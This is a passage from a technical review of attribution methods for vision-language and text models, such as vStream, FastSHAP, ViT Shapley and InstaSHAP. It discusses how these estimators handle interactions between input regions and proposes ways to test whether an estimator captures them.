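The timing of attention is one clue to whether two inputs interact, but both estimators lose it by averaging attention over all the tokens of a sentence or reasoning step. Suppose a head attends to the 2021 bar with a weight of 0.4 while the model writes "40", and to the 2022 bar with a weight of 0.4 while it writes "55". Each bar averages 0.2 over the two tokens, the same as if the head had given both bars 0.2 at both tokens. In the first case, each number may depend on only one bar, and the effects of the bars then add up, because the log-probability of a passage is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. In the second case, the bars may interact.

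vStream's features also leave out attention between image regions, because they keep only the attention from text to image. The four models that Kang and colleagues study place image and text tokens in a single sequence, so image tokens can attend to earlier image tokens. Information about the 2021 bar could pass into the tokens of the 2022 bar and reach the answer from there. The 2021 bar could then have features close to zero even though the answer depends on it, and nothing in the features would link it to the 2022 bar.

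As the previous section explained, the features also leave out what a head reads from a region. Adding this content would help distinguish copies from complementary facts, but it would not determine the effect of an ablation. *TPA* (2025), a method for detecting hallucinations in answers based on retrieved documents, illustrates why. The outputs of a layer's attention heads add up exactly in the model's hidden state, but the probability changes calculated separately for each head do not add up to the change for the whole layer, because the softmax that produces the probabilities is non-linear. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) ranks heads by how strongly each one pushes the output towards one answer over another. It does not assume that these contributions add up to the effect of intervening on several heads, since the final normalisation and later interactions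 can be non-linear.

### vStream's comparison of linear and MLP heads

Kang and colleagues compared their linear head with MLPs of three widths on Qwen3-VL, training each one with three random seeds.

| Head | Parameters | $R^2$ | Pearson correlation | Latency (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1,152 | 0.65 ± 0.01 | 0.81 ± 0.01 | 0.03 |
| MLP-64 | 73,856 | 0.66 ± 0.01 | 0.82 ± 0.01 | 0.12 |
| MLP-128 | 147,712 | 0.67 ± 0.01 | 0.82 ± 0.00 | 0.15 |
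| MLP-256 | 295,424 | 0.67 ± 0.01 | 0.82 ± 0.01 | 0.18 |

The best MLPs gain 0.02 in $R^2$, which is small given a spread of 0.01 over only three seeds. The two accuracy measures are not independent evidence, since squaring correlations of 0.81 and 0.82 gives 0.66 and 0.67. Kang and colleagues conclude that the linear head is the better choice for showing attributions while the model writes. Speed is a weak argument for this, because even the slowest MLP takes far less time than the 2.1 milliseconds per token that vStream needs overall. But the linear head is simpler and almost as accurate.

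The result could mean either that interactions don't matter or that MLPs cannot find them. Which interpretation is right depends on whether the MLP scored regions one at a time or took the pooled features of a mask, and on whether the test removed one region or several. Kang and colleagues do not specify either detail.

The paper gives mixed evidence about what the MLP would take as input. Its main formula pools the features and then applies the weights, so replacing the weights with an MLP would give an MLP on the pooled features. The training algorithm and the code score each region and then add the scores, so the same replacement there would give an MLP applied to each region separately.

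The parameter counts rule out a head that compared the features of two regions side by side. An MLP with 1,152 inputs and 64 hidden units has 1,152 × 64 first-layer weights, 64 biases and 64 output weights, for a total of exactly 73,856 parameters, so the head took one list of 1,152 numbers at a time. The counts don't show whether that list held a single region's features or the pooled features of a mask, because both have this length.

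The linear head's $R^2$ of 0.65 equals the value that Kang and colleagues report elsewhere for predicted and measured drops from ablating single regions. This suggests, but does not prove, that the comparison also used single-region ablations.

| | Test removed one region | Test removed several regions |
|---|---|---|
| MLP scored each region | Neither the head nor the test involves interactions | The head may improve the scores but has zero interaction |
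| MLP took pooled features | The head may have learned interactions, but the test cannot detect them | The result is evidence about interactions |

Single-region ablations cannot detect interactions, because an additive surrogate can match the effect of each ablation exactly. If the MLP scored regions separately, its small gain means only that the relation between a region's attention and its effect is close to linear, or that the attention features don't contain enough information for a non-linear function to do much better than a linear one.

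Only a pooled MLP tested on joint ablations would provide evidence about interactions, and even then the small gain would have several possible explanations. Interactions may be weak in these images, the features may not indicate which regions interact, or the MLP may have had too little data. The largest MLP has 295,424 parameters, and vStream's usual training set of 64,000 measured masks was enough for the linear estimator but might not be enough for an MLP.

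Pooling would also make the coding of the mask important. vStream's main formula counts ablated regions as −1. Counting them as 0 instead would make no difference to the linear head, but it would to an MLP. Suppose an image has three regions that each receive attention of 0.3 from some head. Keeping two of them and ablating the third gives 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.3. Keeping the only such region in another image also gives 0.3, so an MLP could not distinguish the two cases by this feature. If ablated regions counted as 0, the totals would be 0.6 and 0.3.

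Kang and colleagues did not test an attention head, which they mention only as future work.

### Attention pooling for groups of training examples

There is a working example of masked attention in training-data attribution, a related field that measures how much a model's predictions depend on the examples in its training set. The training examples take the place of regions, and removing some of them means retraining the model without them. Most methods estimate a group's effect by adding up its members' effects. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (Sun, Liu et al., 2025) replaces the sum with attention.

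Their estimator, AirRep, uses a small text encoder to turn each training example $z_i$ and the test example $x$ into lists of 384 numbers. Let $s_i$ be the inner product of the lists for $x$ and $z_i$, a measure of their similarity. For a training subset $S$, AirRep predicts

$$\hat f(x, S) = \frac{\sum_{i \in S} e^{|s_i|}\, s_i}{\sum_{i \in S} e^{|s_i|}}$$

The softmax covers only the examples in $S$, so each example's weight depends on which others are present. Suppose two examples each have a similarity of 2, and a third has 0. The prediction is 0 for the third example alone, 1.76 with one of the similar examples added, and 1.87 with both. The second similar example adds only 0.11, and the interaction between the two is 1.87 − 1.76 − 1.76 + 0 = −1.65.

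To train AirRep, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B on each of 10,000 random subsets of 1,000 examples and measured each copy's loss on held-out examples. AirRep then learned to predict which of two subsets leads to the lower loss. Small differences in loss are unreliable because training runs vary randomly, so the training objective excludes pairs with similar losses and gives more weight to larger differences, up to a limit. Producing this data took about 20 hours on eight GPUs, and training the encoder took another 5 hours.

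Over four instruction datasets, the trained encoder had a mean LDS of 0.198 with a plain average of the similarities and 0.262 with attention, an improvement of about a third. Every subset in a test has the same size, so averaging ranks subsets exactly as summing would. The best gradient-based method reached 0.185. Adding attention to an untrained encoder or to the gradient-based method LoGra brought only marginal gains.

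This is a much larger improvement than vStream's MLPs achieved, but it may not come from interactions. Sun and colleagues report that training with attention also produced better representations, which would improve an additive estimator too. AirRep's formula also gives more weight to examples with high similarity, even without any interaction. If the denominator is roughly the same for all subsets, the prediction is proportional to a sum of $e^{|s_i|} s_i$. Like the per-region MLP, this applies a non-linear function to each example and then adds the results.

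The denominator could easily be this stable with 1,000 examples per subset. For instance, if the encoder's outputs have length 1, the similarities lie between −1 and 1, and no example can receive more than about 0.3 per cent of the weight. Testing the sum of $e^{|s_i|} s_i$ without the denominator would show how much of the gain requires interactions, but Sun and colleagues' comparison does not include it.

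They also give a theoretical argument for attention, based on influence functions, which use gradients to approximate the effect of retraining. The first-order approximation adds up the effects of single examples. The second-order approximation contains further terms, which have the following form for each pair of examples, up to a constant:

$$\bigl(\phi(x) \cdot \phi(z_i)\bigr)\,\bigl(\phi(z_i) \cdot \phi(z_j)\bigr)$$

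Here $\phi$ is the gradient of the loss on an example, rescaled by the curvature of the loss. The derivation omits third and higher derivatives. Sun and colleagues point out that the omitted terms act like attention weights, and they describe AirRep as a simplified version of those terms.

The simplification removes the similarity between the two training examples, $\phi(z_i) \cdot \phi(z_j)$, so AirRep's prediction depends only on how similar each example is to $x$. It treats two examples with the same $s_i$ as interchangeable, whether they repeat each other or teach the model different things. Attention from text to image has the same limitation, since it measures how each region relates to the answer but not how regions relate to each other.

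For image regions, the missing quantity could be the attention between their tokens, or the similarity of the content that attention heads read from them. When the image comes before the text, attention between image tokens does not change as the model generates text, so an estimator would need to collect it only once per image. With 50 regions and 1,152 attention heads, the 1,225 pairs would add about 1.4 million numbers, compared with 57,600 for the regions themselves.

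## What do neural explainers trained to predict Shapley values do with interactions?

Attention features may not reveal whether two regions repeat or complement each other. A larger family of estimators avoids this problem by taking the image or text itself as input. Each estimator is a complete neural network, often as large as the classifier it explains, that outputs one score per region. Such a network could in principle recognise that two sentences state the same fact. However, most of these explainers learn to output Shapley values, which divide each interaction equally among the regions involved. The scores may therefore lose information about interactions that was available in the input.

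### How FastSHAP learns Shapley values without computing any

One could compute the Shapley values of many inputs and train a network to reproduce them, but exact values require the model's output for every mask. *FastSHAP* instead trains the explainer on the least-squares problem that Kernel SHAP solves separately for each input. Each training step picks an input $x$ and a random mask $m$, runs the classifier on the masked input, and adjusts the explainer to reduce

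$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{m}\Bigl[\bigl(f(m) - f(\text{none}) - \textstyle\sum_k m_k\,\phi_k(x)\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

where $\phi_k(x)$ is the explainer's score for region $k$ and $f(\text{none})$ is the output with every region ablated. The probability of drawing a mask that keeps $j$ of the $K$ regions is proportional to $1/(j(K-j))$. With 196 image patches, about 17 per cent of the masks keep or remove exactly one patch.

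The sampling never draws the mask that keeps everything, so this loss alone does not make the scores add up to the whole effect. FastSHAP corrects the scores by spreading the shortfall equally over the regions:

$$\phi_k \leftarrow \phi_k + \frac{1}{K}\Bigl(f(\text{all}) - f(\text{none}) - \sum_j \phi_j\Bigr)$$

In the sales chart, one bar alone raises the log-probability by 0.4, the other alone by 0.6, and both together by 3.2. With two regions, every sampled mask keeps exactly one bar, so without the correction the best scores are 0.4 and 0.6, which leave out the interaction. These scores sum to 1.0, which is 2.2 short of 3.2. The correction adds half of this shortfall to each score, giving the Shapley values, 1.5 and 1.7.

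With more regions, some of the sampled masks also contain interactions, but the principle is the same. With the correction, each input's Shapley values are the only solution to a least-squares problem, as Charnes and colleagues showed in 1988. A flexible enough explainer can solve this problem for all inputs at once, so minimising the average loss yields Shapley values without computing them directly. Each training step needs only a few masks per input because the sampling errors average out during training.

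On census data with 12 features, including the correction in training reduced the explainer's average distance from the true Shapley values from 0.050 to 0.023. On three tabular datasets (census, bankruptcy and news), the best sampling method needed 200 to 500 model evaluations per input to match the explainer's accuracy, and Kernel SHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000.

For images, FastSHAP explained 1,000 pictures in about 2.4 seconds, while Kernel SHAP took between 7 and 18 hours. Training took 2.4 hours on one dataset and 11.6 on the other, so FastSHAP would have taken less total time than Kernel SHAP after roughly 130 pictures on the first and 1,500 on the second. The image experiments left out the correction, so the proof that the optimum equals the Shapley values does not cover them. They used deletion tests instead, and FastSHAP did better than Kernel SHAP and the gradient-based methods, though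 its lead over one gradient-based method was narrow on one dataset.

### ViT Shapley

*Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (Covert, Kim and Lee, 2022) applied this approach to image classifiers that divide a picture into 196 patches. Its method, ViT Shapley, trains two networks.

The first is a copy of the classifier that can handle missing patches. An ordinary classifier has never seen an image with half its patches blocked, so its output for such an image may not be meaningful. Covert and colleagues draw a random number between 0 and 196, keep that many random patches, and block attention to the rest. They then fine-tune the copy to reproduce the original classifier's prediction for the complete image. The ideal copy would output the original classifier's average prediction over all images that contain the visible patches. They call this network a surrogate, but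 "masked classifier" is clearer here because it is a full network that processes the kept patches, not a simple function of the mask.

Fine-tuning mattered most under heavy masking. With less than a quarter of the patches missing, most ways of removing them barely changed the predictions. With more missing, the predictions of classifiers without fine-tuning moved away from those for the full image. This supports the concern that some interactions measured under heavy masking come from the unfamiliar input. However, with fine-tuning, the scores describe the fine-tuned copy and not the original classifier. AT2 and vStream run their ablations on the original model, but with inputs unlike those it was trained on.

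The second network, the explainer, starts as another copy of the masked classifier, with the final classification layer replaced by one extra self-attention block and three fully connected layers. In one pass over the complete image, it outputs a score for every patch and class. Training uses FastSHAP's loss and correction, with 32 masks per image and the masked classifier's output as $f(m)$.

This explainer computes contextual scores, in the sense of the previous section, so it is still additive in the mask. The masked classifier is not additive, because it applies attention only to the kept patches. If a class needs two patches together, the masked classifier can represent this AND, while the explainer gives each patch a score of 0.5.

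The interactions are available during training, but the explainer's output cannot represent them. A user could recover them from the masked classifier, but this would take many more runs. Measuring how every pair of patches interacts in the otherwise complete image would take 19,307 runs: 1 with the complete image, 196 with one patch masked, and 19,110 with two patches masked.

### A loss that cannot reach zero

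In the chart example, the correct Shapley values are off by 1.1 on each of the two sampled masks, so their loss is 1.1² = 1.21. For any two regions, the lowest possible loss is the square of half their interaction. AND and OR have identical Shapley values and the same lowest loss, 0.25.

Covert and colleagues prove a bound on the explainer's error in terms of this minimum. If $\mathcal{L}^*$ is the loss of the exact Shapley values, the average distance between the explainer's scores and the exact ones is at most

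$$\sqrt{2H_{K-1}\,(\mathcal{L} - \mathcal{L}^*)}, \qquad H_{K-1} = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{K-1}$$

Suppose an explainer gives both bars 1.6. Its loss is (1.2² + 1.0²)/2 = 1.22, 0.01 above the minimum. The bound is therefore $\sqrt{2 \times 0.01} = 0.14$, which equals the distance between (1.6, 1.6) and (1.5, 1.7).

The bound shows that training moves towards the right values, but $\mathcal{L}^*$ is usually unknown, so a high loss can mean that the explainer is inaccurate or that the regions interact strongly. Covert and colleagues tried six configurations, and all their validation losses lay between 4.309 and 4.332. Adding the attention block to an otherwise frozen network lowered the loss from 4.332 to 4.319, and training the whole network lowered it to 4.309. These differences may be tiny because most of the loss comes from interactions that no additive explainer can represent,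 but the losses alone are not enough to confirm this.

### How well the scores rank patches

Covert and colleagues compared ViT Shapley with attention-based, gradient-based and removal-based methods on ImageNette (photographs from ten classes) and MURA (X-rays of bones and joints). The insertion test adds patches in order of their scores and averages the probability of the correct class along the way, so higher is better. The deletion test removes them in the same order, so lower is better.

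| Method | ImageNette insertion | ImageNette deletion | MURA insertion | MURA deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.951 | 0.951 | 0.849 | 0.847 |
| Attention in the last layer | 0.962 | 0.793 | 0.890 | 0.592 |
| LRP (passes credit back through the layers) | 0.967 | 0.779 | 0.900 | 0.551 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.969 | 0.917 | 0.926 | 0.694 |
| RISE (averages over random masks) | 0.977 | 0.860 | 0.957 | 0.573 |
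| ViT Shapley | 0.985 | 0.691 | 0.971 | 0.307 |

Deleting patches from the photographs in order of their leave-one-out effects worked little better than deleting them in random order, probably because the rest of an object makes up for any one missing patch. Shapley values still give each of these redundant patches some credit. So although dividing interactions equally hides what kind they are, it can produce a much better ranking than ignoring them.

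A test of the scores' sizes is harder to interpret. It correlates the summed scores of the patches kept with the classifier's output, over sets of all sizes. ViT Shapley reached 0.711 on ImageNette, but SmoothGrad, a gradient method that performed no better than random in the insertion and deletion tests, reached 0.703. As with the random scores in the vStream experiments, much of this correlation may come from the number of patches kept.

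The results are more informative for incorrect classes, whose probability tends to fall as more patches become visible. For these classes, ViT Shapley had a correlation of 0.672, compared with 0.294 for the next best method and −0.683 for SmoothGrad.

ViT Shapley's explainer was about as accurate as Kernel SHAP was with 120,000 model evaluations per image. Training it on two GPUs took 19 hours for ImageNette and 60 hours for MURA. ViT Shapley did worse than several other methods in one test, which retrained the classifier on images without their top-ranked patches. Covert and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the removed area, which the retrained classifier could use to recognise the object.

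### Training on noisy scores

FastSHAP and ViT Shapley need a special loss because exact Shapley values take so much computation. *Stochastic Amortization* shows that ordinary regression on rough estimates also works, as long as the estimates are unbiased (correct on average).

The sales chart shows why. A single random order of the two bars credits the 2021 bar with either 0.4 or 2.6, so this crude estimate of its Shapley value is always wrong by 1.1. If the explainer outputs $a$, its expected squared error against these estimates is

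$$\tfrac{1}{2}(a - 0.4)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(a - 2.6)^2 = (a - 1.5)^2 + 1.21$$

The noise adds a constant of 1.21 but does not move the minimum, which is still at the correct value of 1.5. A biased estimator would move the minimum, and more training data would not correct the error.

Noise in the estimates slows training. For a linear explainer, *Stochastic Amortization* proves an upper bound on the excess loss that grows with the variance of the estimates and shrinks in proportion to the number of training steps. In its experiments, training on noisy estimates often reached a given accuracy with about a tenth of the computation of existing methods. For data valuation, which scores training examples by their effect on a model's accuracy, training this way was more efficient than estimating each score separately once there were more than about 1,000 examples.

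The argument also applies to other scores, including Banzhaf values, which average a region's effect over all sets of the other regions with equal weight. Banzhaf values are the slopes of the best additive fit when masks keep each region with probability ½. Explainers trained on Banzhaf or Shapley values are both additive, but only the Banzhaf explainer is trained to match the most accurate additive estimator for these masks.

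### Text classifiers

In *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, Yang and colleagues turned to explainers because sampling gave unstable results. They ran Kernel SHAP several times on the same restaurant reviews with different random seeds. With 200 masks per run, the word rankings from two runs had an average correlation of 0.16, and their top-five lists shared about one word. With 8,000 masks, the correlation rose to 0.63, but each review took two minutes.

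This instability is a sign of interactions. If the classifier, BERT, were additive, 2,000 masks would almost always determine its scores exactly, whatever the seed, because it reads at most 512 tokens. But two runs with 2,000 masks had a correlation of just 0.37. Yang and colleagues similarly attribute the instability to phrases that strongly affect the label but may never appear intact in a small sample of masks.

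The explainer learned from scores averaged over 25 random orders of the words. Computing these scores took about three minutes per review, but they were far more stable, with a correlation of 0.84 between runs. The explainer is another BERT model with a linear layer that turns each token's final state into a score. Training on 5,000 texts was enough for good accuracy, and explaining a new text took less than 50 milliseconds, compared with 3.5 seconds for Kernel SHAP with 200 masks. Like ViT Shapley, the explainer computes contextual scores, so it can give "fails" a different score when "never" comes before it, but it outputs no score for the phrase "never fails".

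### Newer explainers

The classifiers discussed so far are small by current standards. Later work mainly reduces the computing resources the explainer needs or extends it to new kinds of model. *Gnothi Seauton* (2024) attaches a lightweight side network to a frozen image or text classifier without changing its predictions. A single run produces both the prediction and its Shapley values. The side network explained predictions more accurately than an explainer made by fine-tuning the whole model, so a large separate network may not be necessary. But the side network still learns Shapley values, which divide each interaction equally among the features involved.

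*OperatorSHAP* (Stiller, Czaja and colleagues, 2026) explains the outputs of neural operators, which predict physical processes such as the flow of water or air. A neural operator can take measurements on grids of different sizes and shapes as input, whereas FastSHAP needs the same grid every time. OperatorSHAP outputs a density over space, and a region's score is the total density inside it. The score of two separate regions together is therefore always the sum of their scores.

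Their results let us separate errors in the Shapley values from the effect of interactions. The table shows the median correlation between OperatorSHAP's scores and reference Shapley values, and the share of the variance in the model's output over random masks that the sum of the scores explains. Every input had 64 regions. The model's output was either the predicted value at one point or whether that value had passed a threshold.

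| Equation and output | Correlation with reference Shapley values | Variance explained by the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Burgers (fluid flow in one dimension), value | 0.995 | 95% |
| Burgers, threshold | 0.990 | 78% |
| Shallow water, value | 0.996 | 57% |
| Shallow water, threshold | 0.992 | 55% |

The predicted Shapley values are almost perfect in all four cases, yet for shallow water their sum leaves more than 40 per cent of the variance unexplained. The test weights masks in the same way as the training loss, and under that weighting no other scores with the same total could do better than the exact Shapley values. Most of the shortfall therefore comes from interactions, and a more accurate explainer would barely reduce it.

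The explained share rises to 97 per cent for shallow water values when the grid has 1,024 regions, but interactions may still be present on the finer grid. As the number of regions grows, the weighting favours masks that keep almost nothing or almost everything. The sum is nearly right for these masks because the correction fixes its total.

Stiller and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores interactions between regions and suggest extending it to include them. They also report that training becomes worthwhile only after 11,000 to 370,000 explanations, depending on the equation and the method being replaced.

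### Shapley values and additive models with interaction terms

*InstaSHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) connects Shapley explainers with generalised additive models (GAMs), an older kind of predictive model designed to be readable. The simplest GAM adds up one function per feature. A GAM can also include functions of two or more features, and those of two features can still be drawn as heatmaps.

The connection starts from another formula for the Shapley value. Let $I_S$ be the interaction of the regions in $S$ when all other regions are absent, with $I_{\{i\}}$ standing for the effect of region $i$ alone. Then

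$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{I_S}{|S|}$$

This extends the equal split in the sales chart, where each bar got half of the interaction, to groups of any size. A model that stores the terms $I_S$ separately can therefore always compute the Shapley values from them.

Enouen and Liu conclude that a GAM can serve as a check on Shapley values. If a model is additive in the mask for every input, the score of region $k$ is $f(\text{only } k) - f(\text{none})$. If ablation hides everything outside region $k$, this difference depends only on the region's content, so the model must be a sum of one function per region, which is a simple GAM. If no simple GAM can match a model's accuracy, regions must interact on at least some inputs.

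The same argument applies to the contextual scores of the previous section. If regions never interacted, the correct score of each would depend on that region alone, and giving an explainer the other regions as input would not improve its scores. If context does improve them, that suggests the regions interact, even though the scores cannot represent the interactions.

Passing the check is less conclusive when features are correlated. Enouen and Liu remove a feature by averaging over its likely values given the features that remain. Suppose a model adds two normally distributed measurements with mean 0, equal variance and a correlation of 0.8, and both equal 1. With both known, the output is 2. With only one known, the expected value of the other is 0.8, so the output is 1.8. With neither known, the output is 0. The interaction is therefore 2 − 1.8 − 1.8 + 0 = −1.6, even though the model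 is a GAM. Replacing a missing measurement with 0 would give no interaction. So even when a GAM matches the model's accuracy, there can still be redundancy between features that the Shapley values do not show.

Enouen and Liu applied the check to three datasets. In the first column of numbers, lower is better.

| Model | Bike rentals, squared error | Forest type, accuracy | Bird species, accuracy |
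|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 6.6% | 80.4% | 65.0% |
| GAM without interaction terms | 17.4% | 72.4% | 33.2% |
| GAM with interaction terms | 6.2% | 82.2% | 46.8% |

On the two tabular datasets, a few interaction terms were enough to match the neural network. For bike rentals, the important term combines the hour with whether it is a working day, since people ride at different times on weekends. For birds, the GAM used interactions within blocks of up to 3 × 3 neighbouring patches, which closed only about 43 per cent of the gap. Closing the rest may require interactions between distant patches or among larger groups. Alternatively, as Enouen and Liu acknowledge, they may not have found the best way to train the GAM.

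InstaSHAP trains a GAM on randomly masked inputs with FastSHAP's weighting. Each interaction term uses only its own features and is included only if the mask keeps all of them. The trained model provides the interaction terms directly, and dividing each term equally among its features gives the Shapley values. On artificial data with ten features, InstaSHAP learned Shapley values more accurately than FastSHAP, but the data suited it because they were generated by a GAM with a limited number of features per term.

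### Predicting interactions in a single pass

Enouen and Liu also write down a loss for an explainer that reads the whole input and outputs interactions as well as single scores. For pairs, with $f$ shifted so that $f(\text{none}) = 0$, it is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{m}\Bigl[\bigl(f(m) - \textstyle\sum_k m_k\,\phi_k(x) - \sum_{i<j} m_i m_j\,\phi_{ij}(x)\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

This is FastSHAP's loss with pair terms added. By the same reasoning as for FastSHAP, its optimum gives the Faith-Shap interactions of every input, so the explainer would produce them in a single pass. For the sales chart, the pair term would bring the loss to zero. Enouen and Liu turn to InstaSHAP instead, so their experiments do not show whether a network could learn these pair terms for images or long texts, where it would need many more outputs. An image of 196 patches has 19,110 pairs for each class.

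*HarsanyiNet* (2023) builds a network in which each unit represents an interaction among a set of inputs. In a single run, it adds up the units' contributions to get the interactions in the network's output, then divides each interaction equally among its inputs to compute Shapley values. The method describes the output of this specially built network, so unlike AT2, it cannot be attached to an existing language model.

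Using noisy targets might reduce the compute needed to train an explainer with pair terms. One can estimate how two regions interact on average by choosing a random setting of the other regions and running the model four times: with both regions, with each alone, and with neither. This estimate is unbiased, so the reasoning in *Stochastic Amortization* applies to it as it does to single scores. However, there are far more pairs than single scores to estimate, and each pair estimate may be noisier because it combines four outputs instead of two.

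Pair terms have a similar problem to Shapley values. Enouen and Liu prove that an explanation that stops at pairs hides interactions among three or more regions. Suppose an answer needs three regions, so that $f$ is 1 with all three and 0 otherwise. The best pair explanation under FastSHAP's weighting, with the total fixed at 1, gives each region a score of −1/6 and each pair ½. Each region would appear to count against the answer, although the model needs all three to produce it.

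## How can one test whether an estimator has captured an interaction?

An estimator has captured an interaction if it predicts how the effect of ablating one region changes when another region has already been ablated. LDS, top-k drop and the other common scores do not measure this. A better test compares the estimator with the best additive fit on each input, then checks its predictions for joint ablations of two regions.

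### Why the usual scores are not enough

Two estimators for the sales chart get the same result on every usual score, although only one includes an interaction term. The additive estimator gives the bars scores of 1.5 and 1.7. The other gives them 0.4 and 0.6 and adds a pair term of 2.2, which reproduces the model's log-probabilities exactly.

| | Additive estimator | Estimator with pair term |
|---|---|---|
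| Rank correlation over the four masks | 1 | 1 |
| Top-1 drop | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Top-2 drop | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Correlation with leave-one-out effects | 1 | 1 |
| Predicted interaction (measured: 2.2) | 0 | 2.2 |

Both estimators get the same rank correlation because they both put the masks in the right order. The LDS also sums the region scores by definition, so it would leave out the pair term even if that term changed the order. Testing a non-additive estimator requires replacing the sum with the estimator's full prediction $\hat f(m)$ and measuring squared error instead of rank.

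Papers also describe the LDS differently. Cohen-Wang and colleagues compute it over random masks, whereas Kang and colleagues describe it as a correlation "across regions", which suggests ablating one region at a time. However, Kang and colleagues' results fit random masks better. If they had ablated one region at a time, the LDS should average close to 0 for random scores and reach 1 for measured single-region effects, but the reported values are about 0.3 and 0.72.

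The top-k drop depends on a single set of regions, and the estimator affects it only by choosing that set. On maths questions, vStream's average top-1, top-3 and top-5 drops for Qwen3-VL are 0.33, 0.72 and 1.05. The first region contributes 0.33, while the fourth and fifth add about 0.17 each on average. The drops alone don't show whether lower-ranked regions matter less or repeat information from higher-ranked ones.

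Insertion and deletion tests use more masks, but only one nested series of them, which for 50 regions is 51 of more than $10^{15}$ possible masks. The estimator again supplies only the order of the regions. If two regions are equally important, either order produces the same curve, so an estimator that models an AND as an OR gets the same result as one that models it correctly.

Correlating attribution scores with leave-one-out effects involves no joint ablation. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) ran this check on edits to a language model's internal state. They ablated ten edits per text, one at a time, and found median rank correlations of 0.58 and 0.68 between attribution scores and measured effects in two models. Edit size alone gave correlations of 0.36 and 0.53. The attribution scores clearly carry information, but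 the result would be the same whether or not the edits interact.

### Setting up the comparison

A fair test needs inputs that were not used to train the estimators. All questions about one image and all reasoning steps of one answer should stay on the same side of the train-test split, because they share regions and attention patterns.

Each test input also needs two batches of random masks, one for fitting the reference surrogates and the other for measuring errors. If the tester used the same masks for both, a surrogate with enough terms could show no error simply by memorising them.

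Running some masks twice shows how repeatable the outputs are. The log-probability of a fixed answer should barely change between runs, but the accuracy of freshly sampled answers can vary a lot, and no estimator can predict this random variation. This noise affects interactions more than single effects because an interaction combines four outputs. If each output has an independent error with standard deviation $\sigma$, the error of an interaction has standard deviation $2\sigma$, compared with about $1.4\sigma$ for a single-region drop.

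The tester then fits two surrogates to each input, one additive and one that also has a term for every pair of regions. For 50 regions, the additive surrogate has 51 coefficients and the pair surrogate has 1,276. As a rule of thumb, fitting $p$ coefficients to $n$ masks by least squares increases the unexplained variance on new masks by a fraction $p/(n-p)$. With 5,000 masks, the increase is about 1 per cent for the additive surrogate but 34 per cent for the pair surrogate, so the pair surrogate needs more masks or a penalty that sets most pair terms to zero.

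AT2 and vStream need one more step, because their Pearson loss does not determine the scale of the scores or the constant added to them. The tester can fit both for each input on the first batch of masks. This adjustment is linear because a non-linear one would create interactions of its own.

A non-additive estimator that outperforms the best additive fit on new masks by more than the fitting error must have captured some interaction. An estimator that doesn't may still have captured one, because errors in its single-region scores could outweigh what it gains from interactions.

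### Dividing the unexplained variance

The model's output on one input is the sum of its best additive fit $f_A$ and a remainder $f_I$, which consists entirely of interactions if the outputs are repeatable. An estimator's predictions split in the same way into $\hat f_A$ and $\hat f_I$, and finding these parts takes no further runs of the large model. Both remainders are uncorrelated with every additive function of the mask, so the mean squared error splits too:

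$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f - \hat f)^2\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(f_A - \hat f_A)^2\bigr] + \mathbb{E}\bigl[(f_I - \hat f_I)^2\bigr]$$

The first term is estimation error in the additive part, and the second is error in the interactions. An additive estimator has $\hat f_I = 0$, so its second term is the whole variance due to interactions.

The numbers below are invented, and all of them are shares of the variance of $f$.

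| | Error in the additive part | Error in the interactions | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best fit with pair terms | 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Best additive fit | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Linear head | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| MLP head with better scores | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| MLP head with some interactions | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Attention-based head with false interactions | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.67 |

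The last three heads all improve on the linear head by 0.02, the same gain that vStream's MLPs achieved. One has better scores but captures no interactions. Another captures a tenth of the variance due to interactions. The attention-based head predicts interactions so badly that predicting none would be more accurate, but its better scores hide this. A rise from 0.65 to 0.67 therefore does not show which error decreased.

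For some inputs, the output hardly changes under any mask, which makes the fraction of variance explained unstable. Summing the errors and the variances over all inputs before dividing prevents these inputs from dominating the result.

### Ablating two regions at a time

The variance split covers interactions of every size at once. To check particular pairs, one can measure the interaction of regions $i$ and $j$ while keeping all the others:

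$$I_{ij} = f(\text{all}) - f(\text{all but } i) - f(\text{all but } j) + f(\text{all but } i \text{ and } j)$$

For 50 regions, this takes 1 run on the complete input, 50 with one region ablated and 1,225 with two, a total of 1,276. Putting $\hat f$ in place of $f$ gives the estimator's prediction $\hat I_{ij}$, which is zero for every additive estimator. A natural score is therefore the improvement over predicting zero:

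$$1 - \frac{\sum_{i<j} (I_{ij} - \hat I_{ij})^2}{\sum_{i<j} I_{ij}^2}$$

Here are three invented pairs and two estimators.

| Pair | Measured interaction | Estimator A | Estimator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two facts that the answer combines | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Two copies of one fact | −0.5 | −0.3 | 0.8 |
| Two unrelated sentences | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Improvement over predicting zero | | 0.91 | 0.19 |

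Estimator B gets a positive score even though it predicts the same interaction for every pair and has the wrong sign for the two copies. Reporting strong positive and strong negative pairs separately would expose this, and is especially important for a pooled MLP, which may not distinguish copies from complementary facts.

Keeping all the other regions can hide interactions. In the question about the film director's birthplace, the birthplace sentence and one of the naming sentences have an interaction of 0 when everything else is present, because the other naming sentence still supplies the name. When that other sentence is ablated, their interaction is 1. Similarly, if a document states a fact three times, every pair of copies has an interaction of 0 because the third copy remains. The tester should therefore repeat the measurement with random subsets of the other regions, which takes four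 runs per pair and subset.

The number of pairs grows quickly. An image with 128 regions, the upper end of vStream's usual range, would take 8,257 runs even with all other regions kept. There are several ways to sample pairs:

- A random sample gives a fair estimate of the average over all pairs. For 50 regions, 200 random pairs take at most 251 runs, but few of them may interact strongly.
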